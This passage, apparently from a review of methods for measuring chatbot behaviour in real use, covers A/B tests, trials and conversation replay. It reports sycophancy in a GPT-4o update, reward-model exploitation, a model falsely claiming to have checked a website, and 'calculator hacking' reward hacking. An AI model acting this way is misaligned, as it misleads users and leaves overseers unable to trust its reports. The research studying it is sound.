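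Different definitions could explain much of the rest. Rijo gives the share of ChatGPT requests for "practical advice" as 28.1%, nearly twice OpenAI's 15% figure for life advice. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Anthropic that only 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", which included emotional support, advice and companionship. In the Rutgers panel, health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but the figure was 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health questions and included emotional support. The 15% figure comes from an OpenAI document that an employee gave to the Times. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so outsiders can't check what the company counted as life advice.

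Nearly half of 15% is about 7%, so interpersonal problems alone may be a larger share of ChatGPT's traffic than all personal guidance is of Claude's. If both models gave bad answers to the same share of relationship questions, a count of bad answers per million conversations would make ChatGPT look worse. Faisal also reports that OpenAI's model behaviour team found ChatGPT's relationship advice could escalate users' emotions and give definite answers to unanswerable questions, such as whether someone will love the user again. To compare the models, researchers would need to know how often each does this when people ask for similar advice.

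## What model releases and A/B tests can show

A company can avoid the problem of differing users by running an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns each user to one of two models. The two groups are then alike on average except for the model they get. Outsiders can't assign users to models, so they usually have to compare conversations from before and after a release, which is much weaker evidence.

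### How an A/B test works

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe A/B tests of Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new model, Meta typically gave the new version to a random 10% of traffic and compared it for seven days with another 10% that kept the current one. It measured two outcomes. *Breadth* was the average share of days on which people engaged with the chatbot at all, and *depth* was the average amount of engagement among those who had engaged at least once. Meta reports each result as a lift:

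lift = (average with the new model / average with the current model − 1) × 100%

The largest increase in breadth in the paper is 8.8%. If people with the current model were active on two days out of seven, an increase of that size would raise that to about 2.2 days.

Depth is harder to interpret because it leaves out people who never engaged. Suppose 50 keen users send ten messages each and 50 casual users send two, for an average of six. A model that drove away all the casual users and changed nothing else would raise the average to ten. Breadth would fall in this case, so it is useful to report both measures.

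Some companies randomise by conversation instead. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this in two- to three-week tests of software agents. The same person can then try both versions, but a bad experience with one may change how they use the other. This design also can't show whether a version makes people more likely to come back.

Which version does better can depend on the outcome measured. In an eight-day test of a customer-support agent, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) found that the share of conversations handled automatically rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Fewer customers made contact again within 24 hours, but average satisfaction fell slightly.

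Large companies have enough users to measure even rare behaviour this way, if they decide to look for it. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If an update doubled that rate, about 31,000 conversations per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase, assuming accurate labels and independent conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could collect that many in minutes.

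### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI usually judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

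The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with employees. The A/B test included several candidate versions, and the winner, known internally as HH, made people more likely to return each day. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The March update that OpenAI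 restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had the problem.

### Why the A/B test missed it

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the random assignment failed. The test probably correctly identified which version people preferred over a short period. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

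People enjoy flattery immediately, but its harmful effects may take weeks to appear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The paper's other studies found that sycophantic AI made dealing with humans feel harder and less satisfying over time, an effect that a rating from someone's first week with a model can't capture.

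The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both used user approval as a measure. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model did well in the test. OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If an update slightly pleases 99% of people and seriously misleads the other 1%, the average rating will probably rise. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so it can't reveal a fault they share.

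The same experiment could have worked if OpenAI had measured sycophancy by having a grader label random samples of conversations from both groups. The users would have been comparable, and false positives equally common in both groups would have cancelled out. After the episode, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers, who may well spot a problem but can't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

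### Later production experiments

Live tests at Meta revealed a failure that an offline measure had missed. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch increased engagement, but the twelfth version, V12, did poorly. A reward model, which predicts the replies people will prefer, rated V12's replies to user prompts above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors.

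They also found that people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained to predict these ratings scored flattery highly. Meta therefore used the predictions only to help select training examples. Its A/B tests still measured engagement, so a character that kept lonely people talking for too long would count as a success.

Longer tests don't necessarily fix this. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test with about 6,700 people per version. The new version raised the share of people who returned within a week by 2.6 percentage points but didn't change how long people were active. People might return because the chatbot was useful or because it flattered them, and neither figure shows which.

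Companies can now partly predict such results without exposing anyone to the new model. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) had candidate versions of a Meta assistant reply to 4,832 fixed prompts taken from conversations. A classifier estimated how likely each reply was to bring the user back within six hours, and the researchers used past experiments to convert these scores into predicted changes in engagement. Across 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests, the method never confidently predicted the wrong direction, whereas the classifier's raw scores did so 31 times. The method could keep some bad models from reaching users, but it would probably have recommended HH, which did bring people back.

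### Before and after a release

The simplest comparison open to outsiders subtracts the rate of a behaviour before a release from the rate afterwards. This credits the release with everything else that changed in the meantime. *Difference-in-differences* removes some of the error by subtracting the change in a comparison group:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose chatbot A gets a new model and chatbot B doesn't, and researchers measure sycophancy in both.

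| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4% | 7% | +3 points |
| Chatbot B | 3% | 4% | +1 point |

The estimated effect is two percentage points. This assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that A's rate would also have risen by one point without the new model. If an influx of students was going to raise A's rate by three points anyway, the model had no effect. The estimate also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in proportion. B's rate rose by a third. If A's rate would have done the same, it would have reached 5.3%, and the effect would be 1.7 points. People who dislike A's new model may also move to B and change B's rate.

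Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the release, though the groups may still diverge afterwards for reasons unrelated to it. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) used this design to study the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, comparing occupations with high and low exposure to language models. It estimated the gap between the two groups over time, which can show whether the gap was already growing before the release.

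Without a comparison group, researchers can fit a trend to the period before the release and look for a jump or change of slope at the release. This method is called an *interrupted time series*. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applied it to several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 releases, using WildChat to study the diversity of concepts in people's conversations. The method can't separate the effect of a release from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time.

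When a model is new, people test its limits and try tasks they will never repeat, so the first week may be unrepresentative. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour from 7 to 21 days after release. Waiting longer would let more of the novelty wear off but leave more time for other things to change. The mix of users may also shift, as it did when newcomers joined Copilot.

### Changes within one deployment

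A before-and-after comparison also assumes that behaviour is fairly stable between releases. Williams and colleagues tested this with weekly rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile the reverse was true, so the biggest shifts tended to come between models. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for three of the categories.

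| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks. If they were spread evenly, harassment would have appeared about five times a week, and chance alone would probably have produced two cases in some weeks and eight in others. The rise in hate between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from roughly 23 cases in the first sample to roughly 76 in the second, is too large for chance to explain.

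OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so a change between two models, or within one deployment, may partly reflect those adjustments. OpenAI says that one such update, on 3 October 2025, in the middle of GPT-5's deployment, cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. That update was to ChatGPT's default model, so it may not have affected the "Thinking" models that Williams and colleagues studied.

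Outsiders can detect some of these changes by asking a chatbot the same questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with five chatbots for 30 days. Partway through, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface. Its chatbot's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its comments became almost three times as long. The questions hadn't changed, so a different mix of users can't explain the shift. A researcher comparing only the first and last days might have attributed it to a new model.

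### The rise in Anthropic's feedback data

The same difficulty applies to conversations on which Claude users gave feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues didn't attribute the rise to either model.

Conversations on high-risk topics had become more common, but that can't account for the whole increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. Signs that users were vulnerable became more common too. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started sending ratings.

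Better models could even have raised the share of worrying conversations by giving people less to complain about. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 30 that are worrying and 400 that are complaints about simple mistakes. If a new model halves the complaints, only 800 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share rises from 3% to 3.75% even though there are still 30 worrying conversations.

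The increase also built up over several months, whereas a release acting alone should produce a sudden jump. This suggests that the new models were not the whole cause. They may still have contributed, because people may take time to trust a model and bring it more personal problems. An A/B test that kept some users on the old model for several months could have distinguished these explanations.

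### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) calls the switch a "rare natural experiment", an outside event that researchers can use almost like an assigned treatment. Because OpenAI made the choice for everyone, people's preferences between the models can't explain a difference between the periods just before and just after the switch.

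Two changes by OpenAI soon confounded the experiment. The company reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question", according to a company notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

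Several studies examined how people reacted to the switch to GPT-5. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) found that the average sentiment score of users' comments fell from 0.479 to 0.435 after the release, while the share raising concerns about performance rose from 11% to 13%. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used an interrupted time series to study posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), reactions on Reddit in the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with those over the full period, so the long-run reactions weren't very different from the immediate backlash.

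These studies measured what people wrote about the models, which may not accurately reflect how the models behaved. OpenAI says it reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, and some people may have disliked the new model for that reason. The people who comment after a controversial release may also differ from those who commented before it.

Once GPT-4o was available again, people could choose between the models, and those who went back to it were not typical users. OpenAI reported that by January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If their conversations were more emotional than those with GPT-5.2, the model might be the cause, or users who wanted emotional conversations might have been more likely to stay with GPT-4o.

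Researchers can keep such choices from biasing an A/B test by comparing people by the model they were assigned, even if some switch. Suppose a new model would cut sycophancy from 6% to 4%, but a quarter of the people assigned to it go back to the old one. If the switchers are otherwise typical, the assigned group's rate will be 4.5%. The measured effect of 1.5 points is smaller than the 2-point effect of using the new model, but it is a fair estimate of the effect of offering it. Leaving out the switchers would bias the comparison if they were the people who most wanted flattery.

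Outsiders can't rerun the GPT-4o of April 2025 in a laboratory either. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the most recent fixed copy of it that OpenAI has made available dates from November 2024. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

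## Randomised trials that record participants' conversations

Outside researchers can't assign ChatGPT's ordinary users to different models, but they can recruit participants and randomly assign them to a model or a way of using one. They keep the conversations, with participants' consent, and measure an outcome outside the chat, such as how lonely people feel a month later or whether they made the right decision. A difference between the groups is evidence that the assignment had an effect, and the conversations may show how.

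Company A/B tests usually measure ratings and engagement, so they can't show whether people who chat more also see less of their friends. A trial that recruits participants can, but it is much smaller, and the participants know they are in a study.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used both methods to study how emotional use of ChatGPT relates to people's well-being. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyses ordinary traffic and summarises a 28-day trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full.

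The traffic study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A language model checked each conversation for five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. If it found one, it looked for related details among 20 narrower signs, such as the assistant using a pet name. This produced about 36 million labels for over 3 million conversations, which nobody read. (OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to "nearly 40 million" interactions, which is closer to the number of labels.)

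Power users' conversations showed every sign more often than other people's, and some signs more than twice as often. But even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people almost never showed most of the signs. Emotional conversations were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and made up more than half of a few people's conversations.

A pop-up survey received 4,076 responses. The researchers could compare answers with labels for about 400 respondents, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend also had more emotional conversations. This is some evidence that the labels measured something real, though people chose whether to answer.

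The researchers recruited 2,539 people online, and the 981 who finished received $100 each. Participants used a supplied ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of three chatbots (text only, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three daily tasks (a personal topic, a non-personal topic or no set topic). An average of 109 people finished in each of the nine conditions. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

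The reported results changed between versions of the paper. In their summary, Phang and colleagues report that people who used either voice had better outcomes than those who used text, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. In a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

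The earlier comparison adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which was a weakness because the assigned chatbot may affect how long people use it. Suppose an engaging voice keeps mildly lonely people talking for half an hour a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Comparing people with equal usage would then make voice look better than text even if voice had no effect on loneliness.

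The lack of significant effects doesn't rule out small ones. About 327 people completed the trial with each chatbot. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary), so the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect.

Attrition is another problem, since 61% of the recruits didn't finish. For example, two groups might each start with 100 lonely people, who score 3 for loneliness, and 100 others, who score 2, and the chatbots might change nobody's score. If half of each kind leave the text group, its average stays at 2.5, but if 70 lonely people and 30 others leave the voice group, its average falls to 2.3 and voice appears to reduce loneliness. Adjusting for starting scores would correct this error, but not one caused by people leaving because they had become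 lonelier during the trial. At least 99 people finished in every condition, which is mildly reassuring, though groups of equal size can still differ in the kinds of people who stayed.

Participants as a whole were less lonely at the end but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused these changes. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned some of their 183 participants to play word games for 21 days instead of using a chatbot. Using the companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

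### Why voice looked more emotional in real use

The traffic study and the trial gave different impressions of voice. Before the main study, Phang and colleagues compared 398,707 text and voice conversations from late 2024.

| | Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose voice or text | Users | Researchers |
| Emotional signs | Most were 3 to 10 times as common in voice | No clear increase with voice |
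| Effect on well-being | Not measured | No significant effect in the revised paper |

In the trial, the text chatbot showed signs of emotion more often than either voice version. The researchers concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which makes voice conversations more emotional on average.

That kind of selection can easily produce a gap this large. Suppose people looking for companionship have emotional conversations 40% of the time and everyone else does so 2% of the time, whether they type or speak. If companionship seekers account for 2% of text conversations and 25% of voice conversations, then 2.8% of text conversations and 11.5% of voice conversations will be emotional. The rate is about four times as high for voice, even though voice has no effect on anyone in this example.

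The trial doesn't rule out an effect of voice on people who would choose to use it. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and two-thirds had an assigned topic each day. Among those free to talk about anything, people with the engaging voice made more small talk and were the largest group in the top tenth for time spent. Voice may therefore encourage some people to chat more when they have no assigned topic.

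The recordings also let the researchers examine the chatbot's behaviour separately from the participants', which they couldn't have done with a questionnaire at the end of the month. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, as intended, but participants didn't clearly respond with more emotion themselves.

### Why the finding about heavy use is still a correlation

The two studies had similar findings about heavy users. In ordinary traffic, heavy users had more emotional conversations. In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more tended to end up socialising less and depending on it more. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising was −0.217, so differences in usage account for about 5% of the variation in that change.

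The researchers randomly assigned people a chatbot and a task but let them use ChatGPT for longer than five minutes a day, so this comparison could still be confounded. People who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores and still found that longer use predicted less socialising. The adjustment makes it harder to attribute the result to differences that existed on the first day, but it doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may socialise less and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other. The traffic study can't rule out such explanations either, because its heavy users also chose how much to use ChatGPT.

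Changes over time can also mislead. People who started with low scores for socialising tended to improve, even though they used ChatGPT more and heavier use was associated with a decline. Phang and colleagues suggest that *regression to the mean* may explain this. Some people score low because they are having a bad week, and their scores usually rise afterwards whatever they do. A trial that recruited only lonely people and gave them all a chatbot might therefore report a benefit that would have occurred anyway.

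Researchers would have to vary use themselves to find out how heavy use affects socialising, for example by sending daily reminders to a random half of participants. If the reminders added ten minutes of use a day and lowered the socialising score by 0.05 points, each extra daily minute would have lowered the score by 0.005 points on average. This calculation assumes that the reminders affect socialising only by increasing use, and the estimate applies to the people who used the AI more because of them.

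Participants would also have to use the chatbot much more. Those in the trial averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for several hours every night.

Detecting rare harm would also take far more participants. If a chatbot raised dependence by one standard deviation in 1% of people and affected nobody else, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. A trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect that rise. ChatGPT has enough users for such a test, but Phang and colleagues believe people should be informed and opt in before a company experiments on their emotional well-being.

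### Medical advice with and without people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial to measure how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the person asking. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

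The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. Participants worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose a response and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

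| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant listed one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

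People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and they chose the right response about as often. A chatbot that seemed close to perfect on its own therefore gave its users no measurable benefit.

Without the recordings, the researchers would have known only that the models did well and the participants did badly. The second row of the table shows two separate losses. With GPT-4o, about 29 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation, and at least another 31 because participants didn't include the condition in their answers.

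Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to see what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's opening message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a possible brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

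Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than people, varied less and gave results only weakly correlated with people's. A developer relying on them would have judged the models too favourably, as in the tests of simulated customers.

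All three models are now old. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 medical scenarios. They were responding to Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the chatbot choose a lettered answer and had not let it ask questions. The newer models judged urgency correctly 6.4 percentage points more often when the messages were written in the style of a patient instead of an exam.

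No members of the public took part, though, so the newer results don't show whether people now benefit more from these models. The main difficulty in the trial by Bean and colleagues was that participants left out information, and newer models can still handle this badly. With simulated headache patients, GPT-5.2 reached 97.5% diagnostic accuracy when it had the full history. When given incomplete transcripts, it made dangerous recommendations, including advice against essential tests, when it should have asked for more information.

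### Following advice and forming attachments

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has studied what people do after a conversation with an AI ends. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Studies of transcripts rarely capture what people do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues, for example, could identify regret only when a user came back and told Claude about it.

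People who report following advice may misremember, or say what they think the researchers want to hear. Some would have done the same thing without the advice. People also don't accept everything they are told. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

Another of the institute's trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), assigned people to chatbots that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The researchers found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. Adding it made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made the model more distant. Anthropic used the same kind of intervention to suppress Claude's recognition of tests.

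In this trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Phang and colleagues had left memory on for everyone, and later said they would like to vary personalisation.

The effects depended on how strongly the model sought a relationship and how long people were exposed to it. Because the researchers assigned the strength, they could estimate its effect without the problem that affects heavy use in the ChatGPT trial. They could not estimate the effect of time in the same way, because everyone was in the trial for the same four weeks. If, for example, attachment rose by 0.4 points with the most relationship-seeking version and by 0.1 with the least, only the difference of 0.3 could be attributed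 to the model's behaviour, because the rest might have come from taking part in a study.

### How far the results apply

Participants in these trials talk to a chatbot because researchers have asked them to and usually paid them. Phang and colleagues expect this to reduce emotional use, which is mostly voluntary. A participant might have to discuss a treasured memory with a voice they didn't choose, while an ordinary user might open ChatGPT because they want company. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable, but it doesn't make them representative of ordinary users.

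The participants in the medical trial weren't ill. Real patients have more reason to describe their symptoms carefully, but they may also be frightened or in pain, and they aren't given a written summary of their condition. The rate of wrong answers in practice could therefore be higher or lower than in the trial. The finding that people omit important details even with the scenario in front of them probably generalises better.

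Four weeks may also be too short for serious dependence to develop. A longer trial would cost more and probably lose more participants. Researchers cannot ethically assign people prone to delusions to a chatbot that they expect to make those people worse. The people developers most need evidence about are therefore the least likely to be in a trial, and much of what is known about them comes from logs.

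By the time a trial is published, its models may no longer be in use. The journal received the paper by Bean and colleagues in May 2025 and published it on 9 February 2026, four days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Results about how people describe their symptoms will probably remain useful for longer than results about a particular model's mistakes. The relationship-seeking trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, so other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same model, although far fewer people use it than ChatGPT.

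## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can also test a new model on real conversations without recruiting participants or giving users access to it. The replay method of Williams and colleagues takes its contexts from past ChatGPT conversations and changes only the model, so it can be seen as combining experiment with observation. Each kind of context appears as often as it does in real use, so researchers don't have to guess which situations matter. They can also compare two models directly by giving both the same contexts.

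### One conversation, replayed

Suppose a teacher called Priya is planning a school trip with GPT-5.2. She picks a museum, asks about trains, and then asks the chatbot to check whether the museum opens on Mondays. GPT-5.2 searches the web and answers correctly, and the conversation continues for ten more messages. OpenAI could use it to test GPT-5.4 as follows:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent traffic, including Priya's question about Mondays. It keeps everything up to and including that question, which is called the *prefix*, and deletes the rest.
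2. GPT-5.4 receives the prefix and writes the next reply. Suppose its web search fails, but it tells Priya that it has checked the museum's website and the museum is open.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers settle the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, flags the reply to Priya as "lying about tools". The share of replies it flags is the forecast for that category.
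5. After the release, the same grader labels GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

Replay forecast 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 replies, a threefold rise from GPT-5.2's rate of 65. The actual rate after release was 207.

The final step checks the forecast but not the grader. False positives could make both rates too high, and the two would still agree.

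### How good the forecasts were

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

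Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, which uses "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They checked how well each method predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and challenging prompts in 54%.

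These percentages come from only 13 changes over three releases. Replay predicted 12 correctly and challenging prompts predicted seven. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the scores are nine out of ten for replay and seven out of ten for challenging prompts. Replay still scores higher, but ten cases are too few to show how much better it is.

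Because a developer can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, it would be more useful to know how often replay is right when it forecasts a change that large. Going by the paper's rounded figures for disallowed content, replay made 12 such forecasts and got the direction right in ten. In one of those ten, it forecast that self-harm content would fall by more than four-fifths with GPT-5.2, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0 per 100,000.

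Predicting the rate itself is harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers' main test compared replay's predictions with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The table gives the rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
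| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

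−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and a lower score is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. Common behaviours carry the most weight in this score. Replay's gain on lying about tools was almost exactly cancelled by its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

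Assuming no change worked well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Replay came closer to the actual rate than this assumption did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours replay, since selecting those categories guarantees that a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor. But a developer who always assumes no change will never be warned that misbehaviour is about to increase, which is the main reason to test.

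Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to affect the release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

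Replay's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *What is oai-calculator and why is GPT calling it often?*, contains records of web searches for "calculator: 1+1" that puzzled developers and may be examples of the same behavior.

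Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that the audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. Replaying has an advantage over searching old logs because the new model can show a fault that the old conversations don't contain. But calculator hacking was the only new misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common. This one success is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer or subtler fault.

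For GPT-5.4, replay put the rate at 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 21 times higher. To find out where such errors came from, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. In their notation, *r*(5.4 → 5.2) is GPT-5.4's rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and *r*(5.4) is its real rate. The forecast error can then be split into two factors:

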